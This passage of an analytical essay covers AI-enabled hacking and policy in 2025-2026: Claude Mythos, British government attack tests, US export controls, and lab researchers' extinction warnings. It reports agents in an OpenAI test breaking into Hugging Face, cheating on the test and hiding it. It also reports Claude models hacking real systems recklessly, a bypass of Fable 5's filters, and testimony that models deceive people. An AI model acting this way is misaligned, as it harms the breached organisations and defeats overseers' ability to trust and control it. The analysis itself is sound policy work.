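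Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. Graham told Congress that they chose it because American models were the best available, which is plausible but also good publicity for Anthropic.

### Attacks reported since

*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises the boldest objection. Several experts said that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old tools did.

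There was already evidence against this view in 2025. Researchers at New York University had used a version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Michael Coates, a security investor, told the December hearing about a new Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten human testers on a live network, and 82 percent of the vulnerabilities it reported were valid. In Anthropic's own example, Claude takes nine steps through a database before anyone reviews the results. The framework stopped for approval at key points, but that doesn't show Claude couldn't have continued without approval.

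By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting such attacks as routine. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Reuters reported that AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of them, and that the people involved were often overseers. One suspected Russian spying campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, and a group of Chinese undergraduates ran what CyberScoop called an "exploit foundry". The students fit Anthropic's November 2025 warning that less experienced groups could soon mount large attacks. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised AI agents and no longer for their technical skill.

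These reports make it more likely that Anthropic described the 2025 campaign broadly correctly. They don't confirm the 80 to 90 percent figure, because they also come from Anthropic's reading of its own logs, which cover only the hackers who use Claude. Government tests of Claude Mythos in 2026 did not depend on those logs, so they offered a separate check on what agents can do.

The sceptics were right to ask for technical evidence and a count of human interventions, but they were wrong about multi-step attacks. An official who accepted that view in November 2025 would have had little reason to prepare for the campaigns that Anthropic began disrupting the following month.

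## Claude Mythos: a company's announcement, a government test and a change of US policy

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Over the next twelve weeks American officials warned the heads of the country's largest banks about Mythos, set up a scheme for testing similar models, and forced Mythos's successors off the market for 18 days. Outsiders could test much of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos, but not the percentage in the company's espionage report. The table lists the American decisions and the evidence officials seem to have had for each.

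| Date in 2026 | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Treasury and the Federal Reserve warn bank chiefs | Anthropic's own account; no published test |
| 2 June | President Trump orders a testing scheme for frontier models | British government tests, bug counts from Anthropic's partners, private talks with the company |
| 12 June | Commerce Department puts export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | An Amazon report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards; worries about who had access to Mythos |
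| 26 June | Commerce lets listed American organisations use Mythos 5 | Its own review of the risk |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | New safeguards, government tests of them, and promises from Anthropic |

### What Anthropic announced

The announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker into a program. In a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them "without any human steering".

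Anthropic gave details of three examples of security flaws Mythos had found, all of which developers had already fixed. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

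For many of the flaws that still needed fixing, Anthropic published a hash, a short string that anyone can calculate from a document but that doesn't reveal the document's contents. Once the company releases the document describing a flaw, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the text existed on 7 April. Until then, they have only Anthropic's word for how serious the flaw is.

The announcement contained little information about reliability, one of the five parts of a complete autonomy claim. It did not include the false alarm rate or the number of searches that found nothing.

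Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to find and fix the flaws in their own code before other developers had equally capable models, which it expected soon. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

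### The warning to the banks

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted the banks to know what Mythos and similar models might do, and wanted them to protect their systems. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

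Anthropic had discussed the model's hacking abilities with American officials before the announcement. Later that month, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had briefed members of the federal cybersecurity agency and of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the Commerce Department. The warning to the banks therefore seems to have been based mostly on the company's own claims. If officials also had a classified assessment, they have not disclosed it.

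Anthropic's claim was enough to justify warning banks, because a bank could lose far more from a real danger it hadn't heard about than the effort it would waste tightening its security over an exaggerated claim. But there was little evidence of a specific threat to banks. None of Anthropic's examples involved a bank's own systems, and the closest was a browser flaw that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank.

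Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic, however, had said that it would offer models like Mythos more widely once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous uses. Three days after the announcement, an official was describing the company's decision about its own product as part of a government plan.

Other countries reacted quickly. The Bank of Canada met the major Canadian lenders on 10 April, the Bank of England planned to meet banks and insurers, and there was alarm at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that month.

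### The British test

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

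Each of those tasks tests a single skill, while a real attack requires many in sequence. To test such a sequence, the institute had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Testers gave each model access to the network, told it to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens.

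Mythos was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. With so few attempts, Mythos's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

At Anthropic's announced prices, 100 million tokens would cost $2,500 to $12,500, depending on the mix of input and output. If every attempt used its full budget and three in ten succeeded, each takeover would cost about $8,000 to $42,000. A skilled human might charge less for 20 hours of work, but an attacker couldn't quickly hire a thousand such people.

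The test was easier than a real attack. Mythos started inside the network, which had no defenders watching it and lacked common security tools, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access, but the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended ones.

Mythos failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching that equipment, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack a power station or factory.

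That limit lasted only until May, when the institute tested a newer version of Mythos. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be partly luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. Anthropic's partners had been using the newer version since 7 April, so the first British test had understated the capability of what the company had already released. Anyone who cited the Cooling Tower failure as reassurance was relying on a weaker model's result.

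### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic had claimed a leap in two skills: finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the code or inputs that make use of them. The research group Epoch AI examined each skill separately in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), using all the public evidence it could collect. It combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit writing and compared the result with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Along with the British results, this is good confirmation of the claim about exploits.

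Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had identified. Its earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026)). Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) treated the figure of 271 as important new data in the debate over whether Anthropic was hyping a fairly normal advance.

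Mozilla's figures are better evidence than a seller's count because Mozilla was a user that had to write and ship the fixes. But the twelvefold rise from 22 to 271 doesn't measure how much better Mythos is, since Mozilla may have searched more code or spent more on the search the second time. Opus 4.6 had also already removed some of the easier flaws, which would make the comparison unfair to Mythos. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the severity of most of the 271, because Mozilla credited only three individually listed vulnerabilities to Mythos and gave most of the others no separate public listing.

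But when Mythos examined curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already checked their code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools.

Like Mozilla's count, a wider one by Epoch AI can't separate the effect of a better model from that of more searching. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Mythos had just arrived, along with up to $100 million of free use, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising flaws is easier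 than finding them in a large program, but AISLE's claim does suggest that part of the increase came from more searching.

The fairest test would give Mythos and Opus 4.6 the same code and the same budget, then have developers judge every report without knowing which model wrote it. Without such a test, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws but that earlier models had been too. It thought the practical gain was probably fewer false alarms and better judgments about which flaws were dangerous, which would save developers a lot of time. Anthropic's announcement had presented both skills as leaps, so Epoch AI's conclusion narrows the company's claim considerably.

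Other parts of the claim are harder to settle. Mozilla rated Mythos as highly as elite security researchers, which supports the comparison with "all but the most skilled humans", but Epoch AI's review includes no direct comparison with people working on the same code. The total of thousands is still Anthropic's own count. Nobody had tested the prediction that the spread of such models could have severe effects on economies and national security, and restricting Mythos was meant to prevent that spread.

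### Was the restricted release marketing?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He compared the release to announcing a bomb and then offering people protection: "We will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, but thought fear was an effective way to justify leaving control of AI to one company.

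In October 2025, six months before Mythos, the White House adviser David Sacks made a similar charge. He said that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was criticizing the company's influence on state regulation, not judging the model.

The test results contradict part of this. Mythos took over the British institute's network and Mozilla had 271 flaws to fix, so Anthropic did not invent the danger. The $100 million in Altman's joke was also, at least at first, the value of the use Anthropic was giving away, not a price it was charging.

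But the results can't show why Anthropic restricted the model, and a real capability is easier to market than an invented one. The restriction attracted attention, and foreign governments and businesses pressed for access. Partners that came to depend on Mythos would eventually have to pay for it. Anthropic also raised $65 billion that spring, at a valuation of $965 billion, but neither the funding nor its revenue growth during the Pentagon dispute reveals its motives.

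Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the public, which makes the restriction a costly signal, though the cost was fairly small. The restriction lasted nine weeks, until the company released a public model of the same class with added safeguards. It was meant to reduce a plausible risk, because a software flaw is most dangerous between its discovery and its repair, and developers needed time to repair thousands of them. OpenAI ran its own programme, Daybreak, to find software flaws. In June, another AI developer also released its newest models to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request.

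### From the Paris speech to the June order

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that hand-wringing over safety would not win the future. He said governments should ask who benefits when a large company requests safety rules. The administration had already revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results.

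On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought the government back into testing AI models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Companies could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Companies and officials would choose those partners together. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate work on finding and fixing software flaws.

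The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called this a "marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. Some officials had wanted a larger change. An earlier draft had asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical version in late May after inviting AI executives to the signing. Much of Vance's position survived. Participation was voluntary, the order ruled out any mandatory licence for new models, and its opening paragraph still rejected "overly burdensome regulation".

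By June officials had much better evidence than in April. The British institute had tested Mythos twice, and Anthropic's partners had been using it for eight weeks. Anthropic later said it had also worked closely with the government as officials developed the order's approach. A company whose models need testing can give useful technical advice, but Vance's question about who benefits also applied to Anthropic's involvement.

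The benchmark would let officials measure models themselves instead of relying on announcements. But its results would be classified, so outside experts could not check them, which was also a problem with the X-ray laser in the 1980s. And because access was voluntary, the government would still depend on companies to participate.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The next alarm came a week later, before the benchmark was due. On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and the public got Fable 5, which had filters that blocked requests that might help hackers.

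Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round the filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed as partly an accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models.

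The following afternoon the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Ten days earlier Trump's order had ruled out using its testing scheme to create a licensing system.

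Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. But News Times (2026) reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way round the safeguards. The company had also worked with the government to test Fable 5 before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

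Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic later tested eight less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities and all eight could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, a Chinese model already had the ability that the controls were meant to keep from Chinese intelligence.

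Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. After stressing in April how dangerous its model was, it stressed in June that the behaviour was ordinary. STM similarly advertised the Kargu's autonomy, then played it down after the UN report. Anthropic's two statements can both be true, because a model can be dangerous without its safeguards even if a particular gap in them exposes very little. The government could have checked the result within days by running the same prompts on the other models.

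In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked to see the technical evaluations behind the order. They also asked whether other available models had the same capability and whether the department had measured all of them against the same standard. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

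Officials also had worries largely unrelated to Amazon's discovery. They had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to use Mythos, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. News accounts named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and relations with Anthropic were already bad after the dispute over autonomous weapons. Doubts about who was using Mythos would justify controlling Mythos 5 more than withdrawing Fable 5 from the public.

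Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had never controlled access to an AI model as an export, and that its published advice had treated remote use of software as outside its powers. One of Anthropic's customers sued.

The controls ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" and a review of the risks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a letter four days later, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he wrote that neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 needed a licence any longer.

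By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also refused harmless requests more often. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it suggests that the government's own testers did not think Fable 5 had been badly protected in the first place. The company also promised the government earlier access to models, computing power for research and faster warnings about new gaps. Service resumed on 1 July, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the arrangement a fragile truce.

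### Did policy follow the capability or the announcement?

Models had been getting better at hacking for years before Mythos. The British institute tracks the length of the tasks models can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Opus 4.6 could already get halfway through the simulated attack and had found 22 flaws in Firefox, but it did not prompt an urgent meeting of bank chiefs.

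Mythos broke the trend, but if it was seven months early, a model on the old trend would have reached the same level around November 2026. The actual wait would have been shorter, because GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts that spring, matching the result of the first Mythos version the institute tested. Governments would have faced this problem in 2026 even without Anthropic's announcement.

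It is reasonable to react more strongly to the last part of a steady improvement than to the first, because an attack that stops at step 16 of 32 doesn't give the attacker control of the network. Under the same assumptions as for the visa agent, a model that got each step right 90 percent of the time would finish about 3 percent of its attacks (0.90^32). At 96 percent per step it would finish 27 percent, and at 98 percent more than half. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the arithmetic shows how a small gain in skill can turn a model that almost never completes an attack into one that often does.

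The warning to the banks followed the announcement on the same day. Anthropic's announcement probably determined the timing of the June order, but by then tests supported the need for it, and the order's benchmark would apply to any company's model. The export controls have the weakest connection to measured capability. Officials imposed them on one company's models after a phone call and published no comparison with GPT-5.5 or anything else.

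Waiting for the announcement also delayed the benchmark. The order gave officials 60 days to build it. If they had started when the British institute made its November estimate, they could have finished it by the end of January and used it to test Mythos before Bessent summoned the banks.

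## Warnings from inside the laboratories: are claims of danger also sales claims?

In September 2026 people inside Anthropic made a much larger claim than any the company had made about Mythos, and no benchmark can test it. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe "that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him accusing the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any person. Coxon had spent three years in the industry, according to Hajdari (2026), and had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic.

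Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic agreed with him. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Hubinger also conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet. Another researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen "in the next few years".

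### How Congress reacted

Employees of AI companies had given warnings before, but Rozen of Reuters found that this one drew in lawmakers who rarely played a major part in debates about AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, added his own proposals at the end of the month, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). The table lists the main ideas members promoted.

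| Who | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Representative Ted Lieu | Require a "kill switch" that a person can operate |
| Senator Ruben Gallego | Set up a bipartisan select committee on AI |
| Representative Anna Paulina Luna | Hold a special session on AI |
| Hawley | Make companies liable for reckless design, and users for reckless deployment |
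| Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI |

The leadership was in less of a hurry. The House had four working days left before the elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of them for a bill on data centres. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried more about losing the AI race. On 29 September he and Johnson met privately with AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding".

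Three Republican senators suspected a commercial motive behind AI warnings, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it': Republicans scoff at apocalyptic AI warnings* (2026). Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking by giant companies", meaning an attempt to profit from government rules rather than better products. Rick Scott, a former governor of Florida, said that companies used to ask him for regulation because they didn't want competition. Ted Budd asked, "Are they generating their own demand for future security products?"

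Cruz still spoke of the danger as real. In a television interview the same month, he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", and after Anthropic withheld Mythos he had spoken of "very real downside risks", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

Cruz and Budd thought the warnings helped the companies, but another Republican, Bernie Moreno, thought they contradicted the sales pitch. On 5 October, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, Moreno asked Amodei how he could invite Americans to invest in a product that might lead to their extinction (Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). A senior Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, doubted Coxon on the grounds that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

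### Criti-hype, deep hype and decoys

Scholars had been developing the senators' suspicion for years. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, called the problem "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. VICE, which interviewed Vinsel for a podcast, described criti-hype as a kind of "techno doomerism". Recommending the essay, LeCun (2023) defined the word as work that exaggerates a technology's imagined dangers and so draws on its promoters' hype. For instance, a critic who warns that an app can control people's minds has accepted the app maker's claim about how well it works.

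Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists. A later essay, summarised in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, faults them for studying fashionable technologies that few people use yet instead of the ones already doing harm. Coxon and Hubinger don't fit this description well, because they had worked on the systems they were warning about and didn't need to rely on press releases.

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, extends the criticism to the industry itself. The study covers the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* coverage from November 2022 to August 2024. Apocalypse was a recurring theme. In 2023 many of these figures signed open letters calling for a pause in AI training or comparing the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war, but none of the companies paused training. The president of the European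 Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech that September. Bareis argues that the letters drew attention away from misinformation and from a few firms' control over data and infrastructure.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a broader theory, which distinguishes deep hype from ordinary hype about a product. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but deep hype is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check it and it can keep attracting money for decades. The paper argues that fear helps to sustain deep hype as much as hope does, because leaders who warn of catastrophe can present themselves as the people to prevent it. It calls extinction a "wishful worry", an imagined problem that draws attention away from real ones.

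*Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes five "decoys" that distract critics while a small network of companies and investors gathers money and power. Vertesi and colleagues argue that safety is one decoy, because officials debating whether a model might escape control stop asking who owns the data centres. Regulation is another. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license AI developers, and they compare his request with the way railway owners helped write laws that disadvantaged newcomers.

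The decoy theory is hard to test because it covers decoys that nobody intended and treats both asking for regulation and resisting it as useful to the industry. It is also mostly about attention, and a real danger can distract people from other problems.

### Testing the argument

Put together, the senators' and scholars' case against the warnings runs roughly as follows:

1. AI companies gain when people believe their systems are powerful.
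2. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that it is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.
3. Such warnings therefore help companies raise money, sell protection and win rules that keep out competitors.
4. The people who give the warnings therefore have a reason to exaggerate.
5. Officials should therefore disbelieve or ignore them.

The companies' interest in looking powerful is hard to dispute. A warning that a machine could kill everyone implies that the machine is powerful, but that does not make the warning good advertising. Customers want a system that does what they ask, and Hubinger was telling them that its makers did not yet have a plan to ensure this.

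None of these scholars has measured whether the warnings help the companies. Bareis acknowledges leaving out investment and share prices. According to Moreno's letter, investors were discussing a valuation for Anthropic of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue. The warnings evidently hadn't deterred every investor, but nobody knows what the company would have been worth if its staff had not given them.

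The evidence on regulation is mixed, and some of it comes from Bareis. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, helped draft a California bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophes. Large technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Their opposition would be odd if extinction warnings were mainly a way for these companies to get the rules they wanted.

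The companies also disagreed with one another in September 2026. OpenAI endorsed mandatory national safety requirements, and Altman told staff that the company was willing to slow down, according to IT之家's *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026). OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of talks in Cruz's committee, while Anthropic and several safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself (Gold and Wu, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). Cruz's suspicion fits a licensing scheme that large companies help to design much better than it fits the Sanders and Casar ban, which would stop the large companies first.

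Employees' interests can also differ from their company's. Coxon left the industry and gave up his Anthropic equity shortly before the planned share sale. That is a costly signal, though how much he gave up is unclear. He had been there for only four months, Solender gives no value for the equity, and technology companies often make new staff wait a year before they own any shares. He also gained a lot of attention. Even so, someone trying to raise Anthropic's share price would presumably have kept the shares.

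Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so the suspicion applies more strongly to them. But any shares they own would probably lose value if Congress banned the company's main project. Scott objected that nobody who believed the warnings and had a family would build such a thing, and Coxon did stop. Anthropic has long argued instead that others will build powerful AI anyway and that careful developers should be among the leaders. That argument may be self-serving, but someone can sincerely believe it and still be afraid.

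Coxon made claims about both what AI researchers believe and the AI systems themselves. He and his colleagues are good witnesses to what researchers believe, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the belief is true, because people who share an employer and read the same arguments can easily make the same mistake.

The final step fails even if all the others are correct. If someone would give a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, so officials should leave their estimate of the danger unchanged rather than lower it. The sceptics also have interests. LeCun was working for Meta when he recommended Vinsel's essay, and Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about how AI could defend the country.

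Bareis advises policymakers to deny "hypers" a stage, arguing that even reasoned criticism gives them attention. This rule has a serious flaw for legislators, because they would have to decide who was exaggerating before looking at the evidence. It might work against a celebrity with a product to launch.

### Agents that broke into real systems

As part of that evidence, Coxon had pointed to recent cases in which AI systems got into outsiders' computers, according to Public Citizen's *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*.

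The largest known case began as a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July 2026. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports the figures given to the Senate by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those 700 were about 7 percent of all the agents, but more than half of those on the board.

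Painter said the agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. Painter called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident was serious, but calls a lawsuit over it "completely without merit".

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by Claude models between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It concluded that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three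 companies' systems, according to The Indian Express (2026).

The companies disclosed these incidents themselves, but the disclosures make poor publicity. They exposed the companies to lawsuits and liability bills, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered could contradict a false account. The incidents are good evidence that agents can carry out long tasks against real targets without a person directing each step. They are weaker evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use, because testers had asked the models to hack something and, in Anthropic's cases, human error had let them out. Nobody can calculate how often such incidents occur without knowing how many tests ended harmlessly.

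### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's subcommittee heard from five witnesses, none of whom worked for an AI laboratory. At the December 2025 hearing on the espionage campaign, all four witnesses had worked for companies that sold or invested in AI or security products. Altman declined to appear. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, and that it had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. No outside witness was at those meetings to correct the company, as there could be at a hearing.

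The witnesses also had interests at stake. Marius Hobbhahn, who recommended independent testing throughout development, runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Kurt Gaudette works for Dragos, which sells security for industrial equipment, yet he gave the least dramatic testimony. He said that AI was not necessarily inventing new attacks on such equipment, but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". His example was an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

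Hobbhahn called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said that models sometimes knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. When asked how long it would be before AI reasoned in a form that people could not clearly follow, he answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had seen this in an OpenAI model the year before. He also predicted that laboratories could have fully automated AI researchers within two years, a promissory claim that everyone will be able to check.

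The senators argued mostly about what to do. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not slow down if America did. Gallego doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

### When Anthropic understated its progress

METR also checked a different kind of claim, about how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. Coxon's phrase "self-improving superintelligence" refers to the extreme version of this speedup, in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster.

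In November 2026, METR concluded in a review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI R&D at the company was accelerating. METR had seen internal company data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

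Readers outside the company cannot retrace that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but withholding the evidence also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. The finding covers well-specified tasks, and progress on vaguer ones could be slower. But METR doesn't sell AI models, and it saw the unredacted data.

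This result would be surprising if AI companies simply exaggerated danger, because Anthropic's own staff warn about the dangers of faster self-improvement. The company's incentives may depend on how specific the claim is. A general warning about the end of the decade imposes no duties on anyone, but a measured acceleration could meet a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy, which applies when such a speed-up is observed or expected. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as a cautious reading of uncertain data.

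Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic told investors in the amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Securities law gives companies reason to be careful with such statements, but it also encourages them to list every risk they can think of, in case shareholders later sue.

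### What the incidents leave open about extinction

The events of 2026 support some parts of the case that AI could kill everyone, and have little bearing on others.

| Claim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
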